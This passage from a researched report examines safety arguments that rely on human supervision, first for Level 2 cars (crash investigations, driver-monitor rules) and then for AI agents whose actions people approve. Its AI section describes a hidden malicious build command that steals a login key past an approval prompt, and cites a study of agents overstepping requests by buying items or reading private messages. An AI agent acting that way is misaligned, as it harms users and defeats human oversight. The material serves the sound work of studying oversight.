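| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | A truck | The driver didn't respond to an obvious hazard |

In every case, the NTSB found that the probable cause included inattention or distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It also criticised measuring attention by the force on the steering wheel.

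Ford's eye camera measured something closer to what the safety case needs, but where a driver looks still isn't the same as attention. In the Volvo experiments, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and hit it because they expected the car to act. Even a monitor that could tell whether a driver was looking at a phone or the road wouldn't have detected that expectation. A safety case therefore needs evidence that drivers the monitor classifies as attentive respond to hazards.

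### Tempe: a paid supervisor

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Uber was paying an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators concluded in 2019 that the operator had been looking at her phone.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency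 as contributing factors.

Uber could choose its operator, train her, watch recordings of her work and dismiss her, which gave it more control over her than any carmaker has over its customers. The crash undermines the argument that people will supervise reliably because it is their job, although one crash doesn't show how often paid operators fail. An employer that makes this argument needs evidence that it checks how well its operators supervise.

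### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. After Williston, it asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using Level 2 systems in conditions they weren't designed for, and to find a better way than steering-wheel force to judge whether drivers are engaged. Ford made no Level 2 cars at the time and wasn't among the six. Ford later made both changes in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, but the hands-on mode still works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

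NTSB repeated or replaced several of its other requests in 2026.

| Request | First made | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge drivers' engagement by a better method than steering-wheel force | To six carmakers, 2017 | Acceptable response from five, unacceptable from one |
| Define and record the data needed to understand automation's role in a crash | To the US Department of Transportation and NHTSA, 2017 | Closed as unacceptable and replaced |
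| Develop performance standards for driver monitors, then make them compulsory | To NHTSA, 2020 | Closed as acceptable because of continuing research, and replaced |
| Help develop those standards | To SAE International, 2020 | Closed after no response |
| Require cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving | To NHTSA, 2022 | Repeated after NHTSA missed a legal deadline of November 2024 for a similar rule |

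After Mountain View, NTSB also asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for defects, and an NHTSA investigation later led to Tesla's 2023 recall. But six years after the first request for a performance standard for driver monitors, the United States still had none, although NTSB reports that NHTSA believes it has the expertise to write one without SAE International.

The 2026 recommendations are more specific because the two Ford crashes exposed particular faults. NTSB asked Ford to make its monitor add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set more suitable speed tolerances. These requests apply only to new vehicles, so Ford could fully comply without changing cars already on the road.

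Other carmakers should now include two driver-monitor tests in their safety cases, one of repeated short glances and one of a phone held in line with the road.

### The driver's failure and the maker's

Carmakers argue that the driver is responsible. The definition of Level 2 supports them, as does Ford's manual: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." The two crashes also partly support their argument. The San Antonio driver had a clear view for 12 seconds and received two alerts. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, which would have been dangerous in any car.

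The NTSB largely accepts this, since its statement of probable cause for each crash begins with the driver's failure to respond. For San Antonio, it lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the road, as contributing factors. For Philadelphia, it lists the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed controls properly. The agency's rules prevent it from assigning fault or blame, so a probable cause is not a finding of legal liability.

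Neither statement mentions the driver monitor, although NTSB criticised it at length. The omission is reasonable because investigators could show that the monitor failed to detect the inattention, but not that another alert would have prevented either crash. The San Antonio driver had already returned to his screen after two alerts. NTSB (2026) put more emphasis on design when it announced the findings. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said manufacturers and regulators must make sure such systems keep all road users safe.

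Evidence from ordinary driving supports the view that design is part of the explanation. The NTSB cites a study of drivers using Level 2 systems that required hands on the wheel. They received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, so they often weren't following the instructions. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. The makes may attract different kinds of customer, but such a wide gap suggests that a system's design and marketing affect how people supervise it.

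A maker's safety case can be weak even when the driver is responsible for a crash. In a safety case, the maker claims that the system will cause only a certain amount of harm, and blaming the driver after a crash doesn't reduce that harm. All three people who died in the Ford crashes were outside the Fords and had no part in the decision to rely on the drivers' attention.

A driver's own action can be the main explanation for a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 raced down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police he had turned on the car's self-driving software. In July, the NTSB found in a preliminary report that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *Tesla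 driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Reuters, 2026) describes the findings as support for Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash.

The Texas crash differs from the Ford crashes. According to the preliminary findings, the driver caused the dangerous speed himself by pressing the accelerator, rather than failing to correct a system error. Level 2 systems let drivers override them so that an attentive driver can correct a mistake, but a driver can also override them by mistake. The findings didn't establish why he pressed the pedal. If he had meant to brake, for example, the safety case would need to cover pedal mistakes, which better monitoring of his eyes might not prevent.

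The recorded data contradicted drivers' accounts in all three crashes. The Texas driver said the software was on. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph. The San Antonio driver told Ford he was "definitely paying attention to the road". Such statements are poor evidence of whether an assumption about user behavior holds, but investigators may have little else. In San Antonio, BlueCruise's main recorder saved nothing about the crash, and NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that the system was on in either BlueCruise car.

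Condon reports that in the past decade NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology. That total includes the Texas crash, so it needs the same caution and can't be read as a count of drivers who failed to supervise.

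## Design measures that make safety depend less on the driver

Ford could have reduced the risk in San Antonio by building a car that brakes for stopped vehicles at 75 mph, or one that disables hands-free driving at speeds where it doesn't brake for them. It could also have designed a monitor that detected when the driver returned to his screen, made the alerts harder to ignore, or explained in the manual that cruise control doesn't respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The later measures on this list depend more on the driver, so a safety case should rely on the earlier ones where it can.

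Clause 8.3 of ISO 21448 groups such measures under four main headings: modifying the system, restricting its functions, handing over authority, and addressing foreseeable misuse. ISO 12100 sets a stricter order for machinery designers, who remove the hazard by design if they can, then add guards, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act puts measures for high-risk AI systems in much the same order.

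| Measure | Lane-keeping example | What the safety case still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the function | The car brakes for stopped vehicles | Nothing about the driver, for that hazard |
| Restrict it | The system works only on mapped motorways, up to a set speed | The driver knows when it is off |
| Hand over control safely | The car asks the driver to steer, and stops if nobody does | Most drivers respond to the request |
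| Monitor the driver | A camera detects looks away from the road | Drivers who look attentive will react |
| Warn | A message and a sound | The driver notices, understands and acts |
| Instruct | A page in the manual | The driver reads it and still follows it months later |

### Improving and restricting the function

*UN Regulation No 171*, which took effect in September 2024, contains the most detailed international rules for Level 2 systems. Governments agreed it at a forum on technical rules for vehicles hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States or Canada.

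UNECE recognises that improving a system can weaken supervision, because drivers trust a better system more and may watch it less. An improvement therefore helps most when it removes a whole hazard. If the lane-keeping system reliably braked for stopped vehicles, its safety case would no longer have to assume that drivers notice them. Braking for only 90% of them would leave the safety case dependent on drivers for the rest, while giving drivers less reason to watch.

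Makers can also keep the system's errors mild. ISO suggests limiting the system's steering so that an unwanted correction is comparable to a gust of wind, which drivers already handle. UNECE requires that a driver be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

Several of UNECE's restrictions relate to the choices NTSB criticised in the Ford crashes. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance can't start unless that braking is working. Makers can't let drivers set the car to always exceed the speed limit by a chosen margin. When the limit falls below the car's set speed, the set speed has to fall too, although the maker may let the driver reject the change. A car built to these rules might have slowed at the Philadelphia roadworks if it had read the signs, and the driver would then have had to choose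 to speed.

The NTSB wants US guidelines to go further and set maximum speeds according to what the whole system can do. A 65 mph cap would have kept BlueCruise within the speed range where Ford designed its cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles. Hands-free cars would then be slower than much of the traffic on a 70 mph road, so some drivers would switch the system off and steer manually. That would be inconvenient, but steering would keep them watching the road.

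A restriction works only if the car can detect when it applies. UNECE requires the manufacturer to list the system's limits, identify which ones the car can detect, and justify why the undetectable ones don't make the system unsafe. A safety case author can check the limits in the owner's manual the same way. If the manual tells drivers not to use the system in heavy rain and the car can't detect heavy rain, that limit is an assumption about how drivers will behave.

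### Handing control back

At Level 3 the car monitors the road, so the safety case only has to assume that the driver will respond when asked. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. *UN R157* (2025), an entry on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, lists 59 parties to the agreement that apply the regulation. In 2025 the parties adopted a supplement that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess the speed of approaching vehicles.

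When a Level 3 car nears a foreseeable limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must prompt the driver to take over. The prompt must come early enough that the car can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts to stop itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds.

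In the illustrative distribution used earlier, about one driver in 2,000 would need more than 10 seconds to take over. Sleeping drivers would add to that number, but the car doesn't depend on waking them. If drivers respond less often than the maker expected, more cars will stop on motorways. That is still a risk, because a car stopped in its lane is an obstacle like the Honda in San Antonio. The author has to estimate how often such stops will happen and how well following traffic will cope.

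UNECE applied part of this approach to hands-free Level 2 driving in amendments binding on countries from 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires the car to warn the driver at least five seconds before it reaches a foreseeable limit where the driver's hands must be on the wheel. If the car detects the limit later than that, it must generally tell the driver to take control at once, and the manufacturer must show the approval authority that drivers could cope. On the same distribution, about 5% of drivers would take longer than five seconds. The Level 2 safety case therefore still depends on drivers already watching the road.

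### How a driver monitor works

A driver monitor usually has an infrared camera on the steering column or dashboard. Software finds the driver's face and estimates where the eyes are pointing. If the eyes aren't visible, it can use head position instead, though the European Commission cautions that this estimate is rough and can be wrong. Separate sensors detect the driver's hands by touch or by the force on the wheel. UNECE requires Level 2 cars to monitor both eyes and hands.

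The software then checks whether the driver is looking at an area that matters for driving, such as the windscreen or a mirror. UNECE lets carmakers define these areas but doesn't let them include the dashboard or instrument panel. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) explains that his organisation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), proposed this exclusion. Central screens now show driving information and entertainment side by side, so a carmaker could otherwise have counted long looks at the screen as attention to driving.

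A timer starts when the driver looks away. If the driver never looks back, the car has to go through the following stages. The table gives the latest permitted times under the original rules and under the 2025 rules for hands-free driving at 130 km/h.

| Stage | Original rules | Hands-free at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
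| Order to take control immediately | 13 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Car begins an automatic stop | 18 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

Manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages. If each step came as late as permitted, a hands-free car at 130 km/h would travel about 126 metres before the first request and nearly 600 metres before it began to stop.

A separate timer tracks how long the driver's hands are off the wheel. Unless the car is in a permitted hands-free mode, it must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A stronger request follows within another ten seconds. Under the older UN rules that Mütze describes, the car could wait 15 seconds before the first warning and 30 before an audible one. After about a minute without hands on the wheel, it switched the assistance off.

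Switching off the assistance system is a poor response to a driver who is asleep or unconscious, because it leaves nobody steering. Regulation 171 requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop instead. A car that can change lanes automatically must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when that is possible and safe.

The 2025 amendments added a lock-out for drivers who keep ignoring the alerts. The car must disable the system for at least 30 minutes after one automatic stop, after at most two orders to take control, or after at most three stronger requests within half an hour. It must also ask the driver to read the information about the system. Drivers can avoid most of these triggers by responding promptly to each first request, so UNECE also requires manufacturers to set their own limit on repeated first requests.

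### Timers that reset and timers that add up

The San Antonio driver never looked away for five straight seconds before the crash, and glances at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. UNECE also sets 0.2 seconds as the shortest look that can count as renewed attention. The look must last long enough for the situation, and manufacturers must address repeated short looks away, but they can choose how. Two cars approved under the same regulation could therefore respond differently to the same driver.

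One solution is a timer that adds up the time the driver spends looking away. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, used this approach in its 2023 protocol, which counted short looks away as distraction once they totalled 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The table compares a simplified version of that rule with a five-second timer that resets whenever the driver glances at the road. Each driver is observed for 60 seconds.

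| Driver's behaviour | Total time looking away | Five-second timer that resets | Timer that adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the speedometer for 1 second in every 6 | 10 seconds | No alert | No alert |
| Alternates 1.5 seconds on a screen with 0.5 on the road | 45 seconds | No alert | First alert at 13 seconds |
| Alternates 4.5 seconds on a screen with 0.5 on the road | 54 seconds | No alert | First alert at 11 seconds |
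| Looks at a screen once for 6 seconds, then watches the road | 6 seconds | Alert at 5 seconds | No alert |

A monitor needs both timers. The resetting timer misses both drivers who spend most of the minute looking at a screen. The adding timer catches them without bothering the driver who checks the speedometer, but it misses a single dangerous six-second look.

The maker also has to decide what happens to the total after an alert. If one glance at the road reset it to zero, the driver in the second row would get four alerts in the minute and could return to the screen after each one. The total should fall only as the driver spends time watching the road.

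The 2025 amendments partly address this. If a driver responds to a request to look at the road, then looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. This rule targets drivers like the one in San Antonio, who went back to his screen after both alerts. But a driver can avoid the immediate repeat by watching the road for two seconds before looking away again.

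### How long is too long?

Mütze argues that five seconds is too long to look away from the road. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looks away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. EU rules on distraction warnings, which apply with or without driver assistance, require an alert after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h and allow another 1.5 seconds in exceptional situations. Mütze objects that UNECE made this exception the normal limit for assisted driving, where drivers are more likely to be distracted.

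A two-second limit would also produce more alerts when drivers had a good reason to look away, and drivers may learn to ignore alerts that are often needless. The 2006 study measured the risk of looking away but not the effect of alerts, so it can't be used to determine which limit would prevent the most crashes. A carmaker could find out by testing different limits in the same car model and recording how often drivers look away after several weeks.

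For hands-free driving, the 2025 amendments shorten the limit as speed rises, from 5 seconds at up to 60 km/h to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. At 75 mph, as in the San Antonio crash, the limit would have been about 3.7 seconds, and the driver's last looks at the screen were still shorter than that.

### Ways to defeat a monitor

Hand sensors are easy to fool. Mütze notes that in some cars a weight on the steering wheel is enough, and that videos of US vehicles show most such systems working with nobody in the driver's seat. UNECE now requires designs that prevent drivers from silencing a request with a tap on the wheel, and requires makers to guard against unauthorised changes to software and hardware. ISO 21448 leaves such changes out of its definition of misuse. Under the UNECE rules, a maker can't dismiss a weight or a modified camera by calling it abuse.

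Eye cameras are harder to fool, but a driver can still fool one by accident. Tests after the Philadelphia crash showed that a driver looking at a phone held in line with the road can appear to be watching the road. UNECE's gaze rules depend on where the driver is looking, so they don't solve this problem by themselves. But the 2025 amendments require an alert when a hands-free driver's gaze hasn't moved for a significant time, which might catch someone staring at a phone or into space.

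UNECE also concedes that monitors can't directly detect "cognitive disengagement", when a driver's eyes are on the road but their mind is elsewhere. This can limit the benefit of better cameras. Suppose that when a system makes an error, 100 of every 1,000 drivers are looking away. The monitor catches 95 of them, who then recover, and misses five. Of the 900 who are looking at the road, 90 do nothing because they expect the car to act. A perfect camera would prevent only five of these 95 failures.

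In the Volvo experiments, some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, so a monitor may classify a driver as attentive who will not respond to a hazard. A maker's evidence should therefore show both how often the monitor detects drivers who are looking away and how often drivers it classifies as attentive respond to a real hazard. Suppliers can measure the first rate with cameras and volunteers in parked cars, but measuring the second requires surprise failures on a test track or in a simulator.

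There is little evidence on how far monitoring reduces crashes. When a UNECE working party discussed further amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's raised a similar question. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that the head of the drafting group replied that the changes added new uses and weren't meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. Neither response gave evidence that the earlier rules had worked, so a maker can't treat approval under Regulation 171 as proof that its customers supervise the system.

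### Where the rules stand

The working party endorsed the amendments anyway, and governments adopted them in June 2026. The amendments let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, including during hands-free driving on motorways and hands-on driving on other roads. The 2025 rules had allowed this only on motorways with hands on the wheel, and not within seven seconds of a request to look at the road. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticises the change because drivers have to supervise a more capable machine and still intervene in a split second. Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that such systems were getting too close to automated driving.

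Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of adopted amendments, so these couldn't take effect before late December 2026. The 2025 version already has commercial effects. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that BMW became the first maker in Germany to gain approval under Regulation 171 for a hands-off system in the iX3.

The United States has no equivalent. It isn't a party to the agreement behind the UN regulations, and NHTSA relies on voluntary guidelines for these systems. In April 2026, NTSB asked NHTSA to require the same driver-monitoring improvements in all new Level 2 cars that NTSB wanted from Ford. NTSB separately asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing the whole system, including emergency braking and speed control.

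Safety ratings partly fill the gap, though makers can ignore them. IIHS rates the safeguards in partial automation on whether the car monitors both the driver's eyes and hands, escalates its alerts quickly, slows down if the driver doesn't respond, and then locks the driver out of the system. It also checks that the system won't work with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off. In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

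Euro NCAP has graded assisted driving since 2020 and now includes driver monitoring in its main star rating. In the original grading, a car got credit for its assistance only up to its score for keeping the driver engaged. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so it got only 36 points for assistance. This rule is useful for safety cases too, because strong assistance with weak supervision can be more dangerous than modest assistance that keeps the driver involved.

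### Warnings and instructions

Unlike a reminder to pay attention, a hazard warning alerts the driver to a specific problem, so it can help even an attentive driver who expects the car to act. But the car can only warn about hazards it has detected. If its sensors missed the Honda, the car couldn't have warned the San Antonio driver about it.

Of these measures, instructions depend most on the driver. UNECE requires free, easily accessible explanations of the system's limits and bars manufacturers from misleading customers about its abilities. For cars that start manoeuvres themselves, the 2025 amendments require drivers to confirm that they have read and understood the information. The car must request confirmation at least once a month, or every three months if it can tell drivers apart, but not from a driver identified as having already responded.

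That confirmation is weak evidence because many people will press the button just to make the message disappear. UNECE acknowledges that neither it nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material. In the Volvo study, even classroom training didn't reliably prevent collisions. Instructions are still worth giving, since few drivers can guess that a car ignores stationary vehicles only above 65 mph. A safety case should treat instructions as a reason some drivers will do better, and use trials to measure how many.

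### Removing the driver

The surest way to stop depending on the driver is to build a car that doesn't need one. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its robotaxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This shows that a maker can remove the driver and greatly reduce injuries, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. Because the comparison is with ordinary driving, it doesn't show how driverless cars would compare with well-supervised Level 2 cars.

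This kind of evidence also avoids a problem with Level 2 trials. Waymo's crash record already reflects how often passengers open doors carelessly, pedestrians step into the road and remote workers give bad advice, so its safety case doesn't need a separate estimate for each, as long as conditions stay the same. If Waymo moved to a new city or gave each remote worker more cars to assist, the old record would be weaker evidence.

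Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The police and road workers were relying on approaching drivers to recognize the closure. A driverless car's maker has to show that its software can recognize closures too, or restrict where the car can go.

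ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by other road users, as well as remote operation or assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions. If a car needs a remote worker's permission to drive around a parked lorry, it depends on that worker to see enough of the scene, answer in time and be right. The safety case should state this dependence as precisely as any assumption about drivers, for example: "Remote staff answer 99% of requests within 20 seconds, and the car stays safely stopped until they do." The second half matters more, because it means a late answer is only an inconvenience. A wrong answer could still be dangerous, so the car should also reject any instruction that would lead to a collision it can detect.

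Governments have now made the safety case central to approving automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles, from cars to buses and lorries, and some light vehicles. Like the latest amendments to Regulation 171, it couldn't take effect before late December. The forum also adopted a matching global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States, but each country must write that regulation into its own law.

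According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global version requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and make a documented safety case that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The manufacturer must also monitor the vehicles after release and report on them. The draft doesn't set a single performance figure for every vehicle to meet, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

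This is almost the reverse of Regulation 171, which sets timers of 5, 3.5 and 0.2 seconds. An inspector can check those with a stopwatch, but a car can meet every limit and still have a driver who isn't ready to act. A safety case can address the driver's readiness directly, but its quality depends on the assessor recognising a weak argument. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

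## AI safety arguments that depend on people checking the system

Many AI products need a person to check their work, unlike a driverless car, whose safety case doesn't need anyone to watch the road. A coding agent asks a programmer to approve a command, a browsing agent asks before it pays for something, and a clinical assistant suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject. Law firms expect lawyers to read what an AI assistant drafts, and employers and benefits agencies often keep a staff member in charge of decisions prepared by software. In each case, the developer can argue that the system's errors are tolerable because someone will catch them.

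### What carries over from Level 2 driving

These arguments resemble the one for a Level 2 car. The system rarely makes serious errors, and the person responsible for catching them has little to do in between. The research on complacency suggests that people will often fail to check. But some of the differences between AI tools and cars help the developer.

| | Level 2 car | AI assistant or agent |
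|---|---|---|
| Can an attentive person see the error? | Usually | Often not |
| Does the person know the task better than the system? | Most drivers can recognise a stopped car | Not always |
| How many systems does one person supervise? | One | Sometimes several |
| How long does the person have? | Seconds | As long as the agent waits |
| Can anyone undo the error? | No | Often |

A programmer can read a command carefully and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine build command in a project that includes malicious code from an outside source. The build secretly reads the user's login key, but the approval prompt shows only the ordinary command. Errors in hiring can be harder still to see, because a recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant rarely learns how well that person would have done the job.

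The reviewer may also know less than the system. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two randomized trials in which doctors working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. Doctors in this position need another way to catch errors, such as a test result the model hasn't seen.

One person can also run several agents at once. An engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to.

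The developer's main advantage is that an agent can wait for approval. It can hold off on deleting a file until the user comes back from lunch, and the developer can often make the deletion reversible. An AI safety case therefore doesn't have to depend on users reacting quickly, provided that the agent stops to ask and the user reads the request.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

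Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users don't agree to everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

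A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The settings that users choose are stronger evidence that people have stopped reading. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, so the assumption that "the programmer reads each command before approving it" is false in those sessions.

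Experienced users give the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder reports that new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, this share passed 40% among users with 750 or more sessions, while the rate of user interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A safety case for experienced users has to assume that they will notice a problem in time, so their role is more like that of a driver supervising a Level 2 car.

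*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review is therefore weak evidence that a developer also checks the agent's actions, some of which leave no trace in the code.

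Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't use a representative sample, but it gives little reason to expect that warning users about past incidents will fix the problem.

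*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that people may keep approving actions because they are tired and under pressure to deliver, not because they trust the agent more. So a developer shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as proof that the user wanted every action.

### Planting a dangerous command

To measure directly how many harmful requests people catch, researchers can plant one. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic changed only the displayed text, so approving the command did no damage.

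The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The sample is large enough that chance matters little, since the 95% confidence interval for the testers runs from about 12% to 16%. But the result may not apply to ordinary users. Some testers may have approved a destructive command because none of their own code was at risk. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval as the default.

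The study should also have made the testers more careful than usual, because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was plainly dangerous, unlike the build command that hides its effects. Even if working programmers caught such a command four times as often as the testers did, they would still miss it nearly half the time.

People did better on an easier task in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

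More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants encountered it often, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Not every approval was a mistake. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome even though they hadn't asked for it.

Yan also tested two other designs, one of which blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants reported a high sense of control with all three designs, so users' reports of feeling in control are poor evidence that they are in control.

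### When the reviewer is a professional

The developer of a clinical or legal assistant might argue that its users are experts who will recognise a bad answer. Several studies have tested this by measuring automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

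The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the harm was confined to the three cases with flawed advice, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the average difference may understate the effect on those who did.

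Expertise helps people catch an AI system's errors, but not enough for a safety case to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The most experienced group rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and the review warns against applying these figures directly to practice.

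Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with sources. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The groups are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so the study can't prove that the citations changed their minds. But a developer that adds citations to help users check an AI's answers should test whether users then catch more errors or fewer. Developers should test explanations too, because in a randomized study cited by *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from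 misleading clinicians.

With help from the AI, doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. A safety case could therefore claim that doctors do better with the tool than without it, even though they don't reliably catch its errors. Where the evidence supports it, this is the stronger argument because the measured accuracy already includes the errors that doctors miss. It fails if the tool makes a new kind of error that is rarer but much more harmful.

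Two other trials are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted the error and made a diagnosis worse. The AI's error rate, about 2%, is much closer to ordinary use than three in six. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who did and didn't receive a chatbot's assessment in real consultations, and found no sign that doctors had copied the assessment. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

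Professionals sometimes skip easy checks. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the cases would have shown that they didn't exist.

### What the catch rate has to be

Suppose a company's coding agents take 10,000 consequential actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a person has to approve each action. The number of harmful actions that get through depends on the share that reviewers catch.

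| Catch rate | Caught per day | Let through per day | Let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 365 |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | 2,555 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 1.4 | 8.6 | About 3,150 |
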